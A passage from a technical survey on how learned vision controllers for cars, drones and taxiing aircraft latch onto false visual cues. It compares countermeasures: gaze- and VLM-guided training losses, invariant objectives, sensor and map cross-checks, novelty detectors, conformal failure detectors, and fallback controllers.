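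Song suggests that reinforcement learning can join pieces of earlier attempts, including failed ones, into new routes. Compounding errors are another possible explanation. The cloned policy's success rate equalled its path-length score, which is possible only if every successful run followed a shortest path. The policy apparently never reached the goal after a wrong turn, and its demonstrations contained no wrong turns from which it could have learned to recover. Adding a policy trained with DAgger would help distinguish these explanations. The experiment also did not test which visual cues either policy used, and reinforcement learning can also teach a policy to follow false cues, as the CoinRun experiments showed.

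### Training the network to use particular regions

Another approach adds a term to the training loss that penalises the network for responding to the wrong parts of an image. Unlike the methods above, it leaves the training images unchanged.

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, take the right parts from human gaze. They recorded 71 minutes of driving in the CARLA simulator with an eye tracker below the screen. For each image *o<sub>i</sub>* they created a mask *g<sub>i</sub>*, a map with values near 1 where the driver was looking and near 0 elsewhere. The mask also includes gaze from slightly earlier and later frames, with less weight, because drivers remember what they have just looked at and often look at things shortly before they matter. The training loss is

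$$L = L_{\mathrm{BC}} + \frac{\lambda}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \varphi(\psi(o_i)) - g_i\rVert^2$$

*L*<sub>BC</sub> is the usual error in imitating the driver's commands, and ψ(*o<sub>i</sub>*) denotes the activations in the last image-processing layer, which the function φ turns into a single map the size of the image. *N* is the number of images, *M* is the number of values in each mask, and λ sets the weight of a mismatch. The eye tracker is needed only for training.

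In CARLA, the method tested by Banayeeanzade and colleagues improved on behaviour cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% under new combinations of weather and lighting. The paper's headline figure of 76% for driving means this gain was 76% larger than the next best method's. They trained only one model per method and tested each on 40 routes, so small differences between methods are uncertain.

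A test of gaze training with a deliberate false cue used Atari games in which the screen displayed the player's previous action. Averaged over 15 games, the gaze-trained policy's advantage over behaviour cloning rose from 13.0% without this display to 27.1% with it. In Q*bert, the display still lowered the gaze-trained policy's score by 37%, compared with 58% for behaviour cloning. OREO, a method that hides whole objects at random during training, much like Pomerleau's noise, improved on behaviour cloning by 11.3% with the display. Combining OREO with gaze raised the improvement to 29.3%.

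Gaze data show where a person looked but not which property of that place matters. In the driving data, the mask around a gaze point has a standard deviation of 30 pixels in an image 320 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees. If the driver looks at the road 20 metres ahead, grass two metres to the side of that point still gets roughly 65% of the mask's maximum value. The mask can therefore exclude a billboard but hardly separates the road's edge from the verge. Training with gaze would not help with the ridge either, because a pilot over flat land looks at the skyline, and the training would encourage a network to respond to skylines. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also say that their method was not designed for the copycat problem, where the false cue lies in past frames.

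### Attention maps without an eye tracker

Gong and colleagues replace the eye tracker with a vision-language model, a large pretrained network that answers questions about images. The model receives 25 frames from each demonstration, describes the task and lists objects that might appear. A separate detector finds and tracks those objects in every frame. Whenever the set of visible objects changes, the vision-language model selects the ones that matter for the expert's current action, so it can include a pedestrian on the road and exclude one on the pavement. The software draws a blurred spot centred on each selected object to make the map *g<sub>t</sub>* for frame *t*.

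The training loss is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{BC}} + \lambda\,\bigl\lVert (1-g_t)\odot\psi^2(o_t)\bigr\rVert_2$$

where ⊙ means multiplication point by point. An activation of 2 at a point with *g<sub>t</sub>* = 0 contributes a value of 4 to the penalty map, but only 0.4 where *g<sub>t</sub>* = 0.9. GABRIL's loss trains the activations to match the whole gaze mask, while this one mainly suppresses them outside the chosen regions.

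Gong and colleagues tested the method in CARLA on ten routes from the training data and ten new ones, with two runs on each. CARLA's driving score combines progress, safety and efficiency on a scale up to 100. Behaviour cloning scored 47.8 on the training routes and 12.2 on the new ones. In a second version of the data, they drew icons along the top of each image that depicted the previous command. A red circle imitated a brake light, and arrows indicated steering and throttle. The new method's scores, with standard errors, were:

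| Routes | Images | Full method | Map from the current frame only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Normal | 62.4 ± 3.9 | 49.8 ± 3.2 |
| Training | With icons | 44.7 ± 3.9 | 34.9 ± 3.7 |
| New | Normal | 30.2 ± 2.8 | 16.0 ± 1.7 |
| New | With icons | 26.8 ± 2.8 | 12.6 ± 0.9 |

On new routes, the full method scored more than twice as high with the icons as behaviour cloning did without them. But the icons still lowered its score by almost 18 points on the training routes, so the penalty probably didn't remove their influence completely. Most of the improvement on normal images disappeared when the map omitted objects from the preceding frames, which suggests that the details of the map matter a lot. On normal images, the method scored about two points higher than the best gaze-based competitor, a difference smaller than its standard error.

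Results from a real robot arm are clearer. With distracting objects in the background, the arm lifted a carrot in 7 of 10 trials and pulled a pot in 6 of 10. When trained with behaviour cloning, it lifted the carrot once and never pulled the pot.

The method depends on the vision-language model choosing the right objects. The model chooses them at the start of each stretch of video and keeps that choice while the same objects remain in view, so it may miss a pedestrian who steps from the pavement onto a crossing. Road edges and horizons are also harder to mark than pedestrians because they aren't compact objects with a useful centre. Each activation in a late layer of an image network depends on a wide area of the image, so low activation at the position of the grass doesn't prove that the grass has no effect on the steering, and an intervention test would still be necessary.

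### Comparing groups and environments

Some training objectives look for false cues by comparing different parts of the data, without marking anything in the images. A worst-group objective divides the examples into groups *g* and minimises the largest average error *R<sub>g</sub>* of any group:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ R_g(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the network's weights. In the road-edge example, the groups could be the patches where grass gives the right answer and those where it gives the wrong one. The ordinary classifier is right 99.3% of the time in the first group and 32% in the second. Worst-group training removes the weight on grass, which makes the accuracy 84% in both but lowers the average under the training conditions.

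Someone must first identify grass as the suspect cue and sort the examples by it. If one group is empty, as when the ditch is always on the right, the objective cannot balance the groups. Pomerleau's objection to concentrating on large errors also applies, because a small group may contain a disproportionate share of the driver's mistakes.

An invariant objective uses environments, such as towns, and looks for features whose relation to the correct answer is the same in all of them. Suppose the grass cue is right in 95% of patches in one town and 70% in another. Its best weight is 2.94 in the first and 0.85 in the second, while the best weight on the true feature is 2 in both. One version of the objective turns this difference into a penalty:

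$$\sum_{e}\left[R_e(s)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w\,s)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

*R<sub>e</sub>*(*s*) is the average loss in town *e* when the classifier uses the score *s*. The second term measures whether multiplying the score by a constant *w* would improve the predictions in that town. For *s* = 2*x*, rescaling would not help in either town, so the penalty is zero. For *s* = 2*x* + 2.94*c*, the classifier is too confident in the second town and shrinking the score would improve its predictions there, so the penalty is positive.

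If the grass were equally reliable in both towns, the objective could not distinguish it from the true feature. The same applies to the mailboxes in Guo and colleagues' example, and would apply to the skyline if all the training flights took place over plains. These objectives can stop a controller from relying on an accompanying cue that varies between groups, but they contain no information about a look-alike that is absent from every group. Ye and colleagues found that few specialised methods beat plain training in image classification, which is another reason not to expect too much from a new objective alone.

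### Intermediate outputs

Engineers can also restrict the input to the policy, the part of the system that chooses commands. A segmentation network labels each pixel as road, vehicle, sky and so on, and a policy that receives only these labels cannot use the colour of the grass. It could still use the position of an area labelled "vegetation" unless the engineers merge that label with others. A depth map records only the distance to each point, so it omits flat paint, including both misleading runway markings and the centreline. Depth therefore suits obstacle avoidance better than taxiing.

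A look-alike can pass through this kind of filter if the first network misclassifies it. If the segmentation network labels a ridge as the edge of level ground, the policy receives a clean but wrong picture. But engineers can inspect the picture and correct the network that produced it.

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, use intermediate outputs as training targets as well as inputs. They argue that human paths contain variations due to driving style, weather or imprecise control, and that a planner may link these variations to irrelevant features of the scene. Their system detects lane centrelines and replaces each point of the human path *h<sub>t</sub>* with the nearest point *c<sub>t</sub>* on the chosen lane's centreline if the two are close enough:

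$$y_t=\begin{cases}c_t & \text{if } \lVert h_t-c_t\rVert\le d\\ h_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad L_{\mathrm{path}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\lVert \hat y_t-y_t\rVert_1$$

Here *d* is the distance limit, *y<sub>t</sub>* the new target and *ŷ<sub>t</sub>* the planned point. Two other loss terms train the planner to choose the right lane and to avoid the predicted positions of other road users. On the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive, the system had a driving score of 78.08 and completed 48.64% of routes successfully. It did much better than the same network trained by imitation alone.

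The replacement can also remove deviations that drivers made for good reason. If a driver moved over slightly to give a cyclist more room, the new target could put the path back in the middle of the lane, and only the term for other road users would counteract this. The system also depends on its lane detector, so at a motorway gore like the one in Mountain View, a false centreline could lead the planner towards the barrier.

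### Liquid networks on a drone

Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, reported that the type of network itself could make a policy ignore irrelevant scenery. A liquid network is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries an internal state from one image to the next. Its state *x* changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\left[\frac{1}{\tau}+f(x,I)\right]x+f(x,I)\,A$$

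where *I* is the input, *f* a learned function, and τ and *A* are constants. The input affects how quickly the state responds. If τ is one second, the state adjusts over about one second when *f* is 0 but over 0.2 seconds when *f* is 4. The study tested two liquid designs, called NCP and CfC, the second of which uses a formula that approximates the equation's solution and is faster to compute.

A human pilot flew a drone towards objects in a wood, including a camping chair, a storage box and a toy car, in summer, autumn and winter. Six types of recurrent network learned from recordings of these flights. Each network then had to fly the drone from about 10 metres away to within 2 metres of a red camping chair and keep the chair in the centre of the image for 10 seconds. Each made 40 attempts at each of four sites. The sites included a lawn and a brick patio, which were unlike the woods, and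 the patio also contained other chairs, some of them red.

| Network | Training woods | Other woods | Lawn | Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC (liquid) | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| NCP (liquid) | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| TCN | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CfC reached the chair in nine of ten flights from 20 metres away in the training woods, and NCP reached it in five. LSTM, a standard recurrent network, never reached it. Partly covering the chair on the lawn reduced CfC's success rate to about 60%.

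Chahine and colleagues attribute these results to the way liquid networks capture cause and effect, and say that only liquid networks are this robust. The lawn results don't fully support that claim, because LSTM did slightly better there than NCP. Continuous-time equations alone can't explain the results, since ODE-RNN and GRU-ODE use them too and did poorly at the new sites.

Altered training images account for part of the success. They greatly improved the saliency maps of all six networks, which then centred on the target. But some LSTM flights failed even though the map highlighted the chair, so Chahine and colleagues suspected a mismatch between the image-processing layers and the recurrent part. That is plausible, but saliency maps are weak evidence for it. The LSTM could also have done worse because its design was less suited to the small dataset or the chosen training settings.

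Forty flights with a trained network measure how reliably it flies, but not how much the result would change if the same design were trained again. Gerigk and colleagues found large differences between training runs of a robot policy. The patio scores also don't separate flights to the wrong chair from other failures. To test whether liquid networks resist look-alikes, researchers would have to train each design several times, move the other red chairs around and count how often the drone follows them.

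## Checking the camera against other sensors, maps and runtime monitors

No training set contains every look-alike, so engineers also check the controller while the vehicle is moving. They can compare the camera's estimate with one from another source, such as a gyroscope or a map. They can also add a runtime monitor, which estimates whether the learned controller is currently reliable and can switch to a fallback controller.

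### Comparing two estimates of the roll angle

Suppose an aircraft is flying level towards a ridge that slopes at 8 degrees. The vision software mistakes the ridge for the horizon and estimates a roll of 8 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The motion sensors give 0 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so the software calculates

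$$\frac{(8-0)^2}{1^2+1.5^2}=\frac{64}{3.25}=19.7$$

Ordinary noise would push this value above 6.63 only 1% of the time, according to LibreTexts' *Table of Chi-square critical values*. The software therefore rejects the camera's estimate. For a ridge that slopes at 3 degrees, the value is 2.8, so the estimate passes.

The calculation shows that the estimates disagree, but not which one is wrong. To decide, the software needs either a third estimate or a reason to trust the motion sensors more. PX4, an open-source autopilot, can run several estimators at once, each with a different combination of sensors, and select the one whose data agree best.

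The threshold also matters, because at the 1% level a camera that records 30 images a second would cause a false alarm about every three seconds. *IM-GIV* (2024), which combines satellite navigation, motion sensors and a camera, allows a false-alarm probability of 10<sup>−5</sup> per hour. To meet that limit, the threshold in the ridge example would have to rise from 6.63 to about 42, if we treat each image as an independent test. The software would then accept any difference below 11.7 degrees, including the ridge's 8 degrees.

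### When the second sensor makes the same mistake

An accelerometer can't always provide the second estimate. It measures gravity together with the aircraft's own acceleration, and in a coordinated turn the sum of the two is perpendicular to the wings. An attitude system that treats this sum as gravity alone therefore estimates a roll of zero, as the sensor maker VectorNav explains in its teaching page *Attitude & Heading Reference System (AHRS)*. Once the aircraft has banked to match the ridge, the camera and the accelerometer both indicate level flight, so their difference is zero and the test passes.

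The test can catch the error only while the aircraft is still rolling into the turn. The difference starts at 8 degrees and falls below the 1% threshold once the aircraft has banked by 3.4 degrees. At a roll rate of 10 degrees per second, that takes a third of a second, or about ten images.

A gyroscope can reveal the turn, because it measures rotation directly. From the turn rate ω and the speed *V*, the software can calculate the bank angle φ by rearranging the earlier formula for a coordinated turn:

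$$\varphi=\arctan\frac{\omega V}{g}=\arctan\frac{0.092\times 15}{9.81}\approx 8^\circ$$

Satellite positions also show the turn, since the aircraft's track over the ground changes direction at the same rate. Speleotrove's *Pilot assist*, which describes an experimental cockpit display, notes that this method has a delay but does not drift. Gyroscopes respond quickly, but they drift, and a constant error of 0.05 degrees per second adds up to 3 degrees in a minute.

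*Fundamentals of Small UAS Flight* (Barton, 2012) explains how small drones combine these measurements. The software calculates the acceleration caused by the turn from the gyroscope readings and a speed from satellite navigation or an airspeed sensor. It subtracts this acceleration from the accelerometer reading, which leaves gravity, and uses the result to correct the gyroscopes' drift. *A complementary filter for attitude estimation of a fixed-wing UAV* (Euston, Coote and colleagues, 2008) tests an airspeed-based version of this correction on recorded flight data. With the correction, the motion sensors in the ridge example give a roll of 8 degrees while the camera gives 0, and the test value is 19.7 again.

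A second sensor is useful only if it doesn't fail in the same situations as the camera. Some cheap drones find the horizon with heat sensors, because the sky is usually colder than the ground. Barton warns that these drones must fly above large obstructions on the horizon. A ridge is warm like other ground, so a heat sensor might give much the same wrong roll angle as the camera. If each sensor fails on 1% of flights, both fail on one flight in 10,000 when the causes are unrelated, but on one in 100 when the same ridges cause all the failures.

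Some safety modules have no second sensor. *CARE* (Kim, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes one that adjusts a navigation policy's planned path to avoid obstacles without additional range sensors. It reduced collisions by up to 100% in tests on real robots. The module can therefore correct some of the policy's errors, but a scene that misleads the camera could affect both the module and the policy.

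### Maps

A map can reveal a false cue that motion sensors miss. When the aircraft follows a marking 6 metres to the right of the runway's centreline, its wheel sensors, gyroscopes and accelerometers detect nothing unusual, because it is taxiing straight ahead. A satellite position combined with an airport map would place it 6 metres from the centreline, while the camera-based estimate of that distance is zero.

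Whether the software detects the error depends on how accurate the satellite position is. Suppose the camera's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the position from satellite and map has a standard deviation of 3 metres, the test value is 36/9.25 = 3.9, and the camera's estimate passes. If that standard deviation is 1 metre instead, the test value is 28.8, and the software detects the error.

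Terrain maps could help with the ridge. Given the aircraft's approximate position and heading, the software can calculate where the skyline should slope. On roads, a map can show that two converging lines are railway tracks. But a map may be out of date, for example after roadworks have moved the lanes, and a vehicle that always prioritized the map over the camera would then reject a correct image.

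Checking one part of an image against another takes fewer resources but is a weaker check. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) adapts a method from satellite navigation to landing with a camera. The software finds known points on the runway, calculates the aircraft position that fits them best, and measures the remaining mismatch. Four runway corners give eight image coordinates, while the aircraft's position and attitude are six unknowns, so two coordinates are left over as a check. One misplaced corner would usually produce a poor fit. But if the software mistakes a parallel runway of the same size for the target, all four corners fit perfectly and the position is wrong by the distance between the runways.

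The satellite method also calculates a protection level, the largest error that the test is not expected to detect. According to *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019), two standard versions of this calculation assume that at most one measurement is faulty after the test. The wrong runway breaks that assumption because it makes all the measurements wrong together.

### Consistency over time

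The 3-degree ridge passed the test on a single image, but its error stays roughly the same from one image to the next. *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) recommends testing single readings to catch sudden spikes and monitoring a sequence of readings to catch slow drifts and constant biases. If the noise were independent between readings, averaging three of them would raise the test value for the 3-degree ridge from 2.8 to 8.3, above the threshold.

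The improvement may be much smaller in practice if the motion sensors' uncertainty of 1.5 degrees comes from a constant offset, because averaging then reduces only the camera's noise. With 30 images the value is 9/(1/30 + 2.25) = 3.9, and averaging more images can never raise it above 4. Engineers would need better motion sensors to detect this ridge reliably.

Software can also test whether a change in the estimate is physically possible. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s can't move more than 17 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second. If its estimated distance from the centreline jumps by 6 metres between two images taken that far apart, the network has probably switched to another line. This check would miss a marking that was already misleading the network when the aircraft started, or one that branches off gradually from the centreline.

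### Depth

A depth sensor can detect an obstacle even when the policy steers toward it. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) compared ways to predict collisions by simulated robots that follow written directions, using a measure where 1 is a perfect warning signal and 0.5 is random guessing. Signals from the policies' own outputs scored 0.301 to 0.673. On one benchmark, the distances to nearby surfaces scored 0.759 to 0.832, and the robot's recent movements scored 0.862 to 0.981.

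The movement history scored well largely because robots that had hit something often hit it again. It can't predict the first contact, so the robot needs depth for that. But depth missed some invisible boundaries that stopped the robot in the simulator.

*DevGRU* (2026) uses depth images to correct a policy while it runs. A separate network estimates the probability of a collision from a depth image, and the software changes the planned intermediate goals when that probability is high. But the policy receives the same depth images, so both networks could miss an obstacle that the sensor fails to register.

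A depth sensor helps with false cues only when following them leads to a collision or when their shape differs from the target's. It can distinguish a shadow from a kerb but not one painted line from another, and a mountain ridge is usually beyond the range of a small drone's sensor.

### Monitoring for unfamiliar images

The checks so far require a second measurement of the same quantity. Novelty detection needs only the camera, since it tests whether an image resembles the training images. In an influential early paper, *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar images well, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the image is new.

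A simple way to set the alarm threshold is to take a high percentile of the errors on the training images. *Evaluating the Use of Reconstruction Error for Novelty Localization* (2021) credits this method to Richter and Roy, whose robot drove 50% faster than a cautious baseline in familiar kinds of places and returned to the cautious behaviour in new ones.

This score has little to do with whether the policy will make a mistake. Suppose the score is the average error over all pixels. A misleading runway marking that covers 1% of the image and has ten times the usual error raises the average by 9%. A harmless new billboard that covers 20% of the image and has three times the usual error raises it by 40%. An alarm set at 20% above normal would go off for the billboard but not for the marking.

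An autoencoder trained over plains might not have a large reconstruction error on a ridge. It has learned to reconstruct a bright area above a dark one, and that may be enough to reconstruct a dark ridge under a bright sky.

*Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (2019) addresses the billboard problem by converting each image to a saliency map before it reaches the autoencoder. This method outperformed earlier ones on driving images. It may not help much with look-alikes, though, because a marking that activates the same features as a centreline could produce a familiar saliency map.

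Engineers can also estimate the policy's uncertainty. They train several networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and raise an alarm when the outputs disagree. This could work where the starting weights determine which cue a network follows, as they did in one experiment by Gerigk and colleagues. But if the training data favour the same false cue in every network, the networks will all produce the same wrong output.

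Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether disagreement among five versions of TaxiNet, the network that steers a simulated Cessna along a runway centreline, could warn of failures. The networks agreed closely at some positions from which the aircraft would leave the runway, and disagreed at some positions near the centre from which it would not. A method that compares the network's response to an image with its responses in training was more promising, but missed many failures on the left side of the runway.

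Even an alarm based on the true size of the network's error would sometimes be wrong. Chakraborty and colleagues found positions where the aircraft recovered from a large error, and others where a small error led it off the runway.

### A detector trained on failures

They therefore trained a detector to predict the outcome of the whole run. They had already used reachability analysis to find the positions from which TaxiNet would steer the aircraft off the runway. They rendered images from both these and safe positions, and automatically labelled each image safe or unsafe. They trained the detector, a standard image network, on 240,000 images of three runways in the morning and at night. The 120,000 test images showed those runways and two new ones in the evening.

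The detector outputs a probability σ that an image is unsafe, and the team used conformal prediction to decide how high σ must be for an alarm. This method sets the threshold from examples that the network did not train on:

1. Collect *n* unsafe images and calculate 1 − σ for each, so that a high value means the detector wrongly considers the image safe.
2. Sort these values and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable share of misses. Call it *q*.
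3. Raise an alarm during operation whenever σ is at least 1 − *q*.

With 1,000 unsafe images and α = 0.5%, *q* is the 996th value, so the detector catches at least 996 of them. The method guarantees a probability of at least 99.5% of catching a new unsafe image. In the experiment, *q* was 0.981, so a σ of only 0.019 was enough to trigger an alarm.

The table shows recall, the share of unsafe images that the detector caught, and accuracy, the share of all images that it classified correctly. The results are for clear evenings:

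| Runway | In training? | Recall, σ ≥ 0.5 | Accuracy, σ ≥ 0.5 | Recall, σ ≥ 0.019 | Accuracy, σ ≥ 0.019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | Yes | 98.8% | 95.3% | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| Atlanta | Yes | 99.4% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| Eielson | Yes | 98.1% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Newark | No | 95.3% | 94.9% | 98.1% | 89.0% |
| San Francisco | No | 99.4% | 84.8% | 99.9% | 72.3% |

These are strong results for runways the detector had never trained on, but recall at Newark was below the guaranteed 99.5%. The guarantee assumes that new images are exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning roughly that both come from the same mixture of conditions. A new runway and the evening light both break this assumption. When Chakraborty and colleagues added test images to the calibration set, recall at Newark rose to 98.7%, but accuracy fell to 84.8%. An operator would need labelled images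 from the new airport to recalibrate this way.

At San Francisco, almost all the errors were false alarms, which affected more than a quarter of the images. The test images came from randomly chosen positions, so the rate during ordinary taxiing could be quite different.

The detector learned to recognise some look-alikes, flagging images in which TaxiNet confused a runway marking with the centreline. It also correctly accepted a night image from a position that was unsafe by day, because the lights along the centreline helped TaxiNet at night. But it often missed failures caused by yellow lines on a test runway, since no training runway had any. Even when its conditions are met, the guarantee allows such misses, because it applies to unsafe images as a whole. If yellow lines caused only 0.5% of unsafe images, a detector could miss all of those and still catch the other 99.5%.

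Chakraborty and colleagues also used the failures to improve TaxiNet itself. They added images from unsafe positions at Grant County to the network's original training data, labelled them with the true position and heading, and trained it further. The set of starting states that led off the runway shrank by 20%. At Atlanta, the network's average error fell by 10% over 125 simulated runs. But the retrained controller did worse from some starting states, and it still failed at Atlanta where another runway joined from the right. The added images did not include that layout.

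### Detecting a failure and recovering from it

Collecting failures is harder without a good simulator. Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, start from successful demonstrations alone and build the detector into the policy. They retrain the policy so that its internal features keep what helps to predict the expert's command and discard other information about the image. Each feature becomes a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ², and training keeps these curves close to a standard one with mean 0 and variance 1. During operation, the software adds up the deviations of all the features:

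$$\sum \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right)$$

A feature with the standard curve adds nothing to the total, while one with a mean of 3 and a variance of 1 adds 4.5. If the total exceeds a limit set by conformal prediction, the software calculates which image regions raised the total. The robot turns away from the problem if it is on the left or right, and otherwise retraces its recent movements. If several attempts fail, the robot stops and asks for help.

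Wang and colleagues tested this on a four-legged robot, with 20 trials for each kind of failure. With their main policy, the robot detected every blacked-out camera, every blocked path, and 18 of 20 people or objects that suddenly appeared close by. It handled 17 of those 18 correctly. A version that chose its recovery movements at random handled 11, so knowing the problem's location helped. The robot escaped from cluttered spots in 75% of trials, against 55% for the random version. In the other trials, misleading image regions sometimes led it back into the clutter.

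In a separate test on 180 recorded sequences, the method also detected failures better than autoencoders did. The autoencoders missed some blocked paths with little visual detail and raised false alarms at fine textures.

None of these failures involved a look-alike, and discarding irrelevant information may make look-alikes harder to detect. If a policy trained over plains discards rock texture, a ridge could produce nearly the same features as the horizon and so receive a low score.

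Language models might help when a familiar object appears in the wrong context. If the software describes a scene as containing a stop sign on an advertising poster, a language model could infer that the car need not stop. Wang and colleagues cite two methods, from 2024 and 2025, that use language models to find and explain failures, but object that they are inefficient and lack insight into how a particular policy fails. Delay is also a problem, since a drone flying at 15 m/s covers 30 metres during a two-second wait for an answer. And if the description already calls a ridge "the horizon", the language model receives no evidence of the mistake. The robots in *Successful but Unsafe* follow written directions, but their own outputs were poor at predicting collisions, so a policy that can process language is not necessarily a good monitor of itself.

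### What the fallback controller needs

An alarm helps only if the vehicle has a better action available. When an alarm flags the camera's estimate of the horizon, an aircraft can level its wings using gyroscopes and speed measurements, but not that estimate. A car can often stop, but it should not stop on a railway crossing.

Chakraborty and colleagues tried two fallbacks for TaxiNet. One replaced the camera's estimates with simulated satellite measurements whose errors had a standard deviation of 1 metre and 1 degree, which greatly reduced the number of starting states that led off the runway. The other kept the camera but lowered the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s for every image that caused an alarm, which reduced the share of failing states from 25.75% to 14.83%. But the analysis looked only ten seconds ahead, so some of the slowed aircraft may still have reached the edge later.

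Slowing down works only if the alarms start early. The software processes 25 images a second, so if every image causes an alarm, the aircraft takes 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop from 5 m/s. In the earlier example of a marking that runs outwards at 3 degrees, the aircraft reaches the edge after 76 metres, so the alarms must start within about five seconds. *Learning Social Navigation from Demonstrations with Conditional Neural Processes* (2022) reports a case in which one of two detectors warned a robot among pedestrians too late for it to recover.

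When the policy makes a risky decision, the vehicle usually can't avoid the risk by taking the policy's second choice. *Successful but Unsafe* found that only 0.4% to 4.0% of risky decisions had a safe alternative that the policy rated nearly as highly.

Ward, Paral and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments*, measured what a separate fallback costs. Their simulated drone switches from a fast learned controller to a slower, more careful one when its surroundings look unfamiliar. It uses a three-dimensional map of distances to obstacles instead of a camera, so the study tests the switching but not the detection of false visual cues. The drone trained in mine tunnels and then also flew in a large underground chamber, with 100 flights in each:

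| Controller | Success, tunnels | Average time, tunnels | Success, chamber | Average time, chamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 88% | 43 s | 76% | 38 s |
| Careful | 93% | 145 s | 86% | 133 s |
| Switching | 92% | 46 s | 84% | 51 s |

The switching controller succeeded almost as often as the careful one, in well under half the time. But in a simpler space with pillars, a standard planner without switching succeeded on 93% of flights and took 37 seconds on average, while the switching controller succeeded on 92% and took 51 seconds.

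False alarms waste time when the fallback is slow. If one image in 1,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 99.5% of the dangerous images but also raises an alarm on 5% of the harmless ones, about 49 of every 50 alarms are false. Engineers could require five alarms in a row before triggering the fallback, which delays the response by only a fifth of a second at 25 images a second. This removes isolated false alarms, but not those caused by an unfamiliar runway that stays in view.

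Frequent switching to a safety controller can itself be a hazard. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018) points out that sudden switches make a vehicle's driving uncomfortable and hard to predict. Its method keeps the vehicle away from situations where the network is uncertain, so the safety controller rarely has to intervene. This works only if the uncertainty rises before the vehicle is in danger, and a convincing look-alike may keep the uncertainty low.

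## What large pretrained models change

Most of the controllers discussed so far learned from data that engineers collected for a single task. Many robot builders now start from a network already trained on a much larger collection of images, text or robot recordings and fine-tune it, meaning they continue training it on their own task.

Pretraining should help against false cues. A network pretrained on photographs from around the world has probably learned features that separate rock from fields, even if all its training flights were over plains. Richer features also make the target easier for the policy to detect, which made the road-edge classifier much less dependent on grass. A model trained on text may also contain facts missing from steering data, such as that glass doors reflect.

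However, fine-tuning still rewards only correct commands. A network fine-tuned only over plains may have features that identify a ridge, but its policy can fail to use them and bank the aircraft to match the ridge. Larger datasets can also add false cues, as Xing and colleagues found in robot data pooled from many laboratories. In tests so far, pretraining has reduced some confusions, but models still often choose wrongly among similar things or do not use information they contain.

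### The third door on the left

In *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026) tested five pretrained navigation models on two real robots, a four-legged Spot and a tracked vehicle called Bunker. A person first steered the robot along each route while it recorded photographs at regular intervals. The model then had to repeat the route by estimating which photograph was closest to the current view and heading for the next one.

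In one test, Spot had to leave through one door and enter the third door on the left, passing two other open doors on the way. In another, Bunker crossed a snowy car park. Both routes were about 20 metres long. Bunker also drove down a short corridor and around an office, where the team counted collisions, because Bunker has no built-in system to prevent them. The distances are averages of how much of the route was left when the robot stopped:

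| Model | Doors: reported arrival | Doors: distance left | Snow: reported arrival | Snow: distance left | Collisions, corridor | Collisions, office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 2 of 3 | 0.9 m | 3 of 3 | 1.1 m | 0 of 3 | 5 of 10 |
| ViNT | 2 of 5 | 3.1 m | 3 of 3 | 10.0 m | 0 of 3 | 1 of 10 |
| NoMaD | 5 of 5 | 8.0 m | 3 of 3 | 10.8 m | 3 of 3 | 2 of 10 |
| NaviBridger | 3 of 5 | 11.2 m | 3 of 3 | 4.8 m | 2 of 3 | 9 of 10 |
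| CrossFormer | 5 of 5 | 10.6 m | – | – | 3 of 3 | – |

NoMaD and CrossFormer reported arrival in every trial with the doors, although they were far from the goal on average. Guerrier and colleagues conclude that most of the models recognise doorways but struggle to tell similar rooms apart. But similar views did not always cause errors. On a route with two identical-looking staircases, GNM, ViNT and NoMaD reported arrival in every trial and stopped within about a metre of the goal on average. That route was only six metres long, so there were fewer photographs for the models to confuse.

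In the snow, ViNT and NoMaD reported arrival with more than half of the route left. For three of the models, the final camera images matched the goal photographs better in the snow than at the doors, which the team takes as a sign that repetitive interiors are harder for these networks than bad weather. The distances only partly support this, because ViNT and NoMaD stopped farther from the goal in the snow. The two tests also used different robots.

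To test the effects of sun flare and motion blur, the team altered the stored photographs of the corridor and left the live camera images unchanged. GNM and ViNT, the only models that had completed the corridor without a collision, still stopped 0.2 to 0.6 metres from the goal on average, but they signalled arrival in only 8 of 12 trials, compared with all 6 trials with unaltered photographs. The changes therefore seem to have affected goal recognition more than steering, though a straight corridor under four metres long requires little steering.

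The team attributes the collisions to a lack of obstacles and recoveries in the training data. These collisions are not evidence that the robots were following false cues.

These models are also a weak test of broad pretraining, since GNM and ViNT trained on only 70 and 80 hours of robot data, respectively. But training on more hours of data may not solve the problem. Milikic and colleagues' network learned from about 3,000 hours of video, and their robot still stopped at views that only resembled the goal.

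### A stronger image encoder

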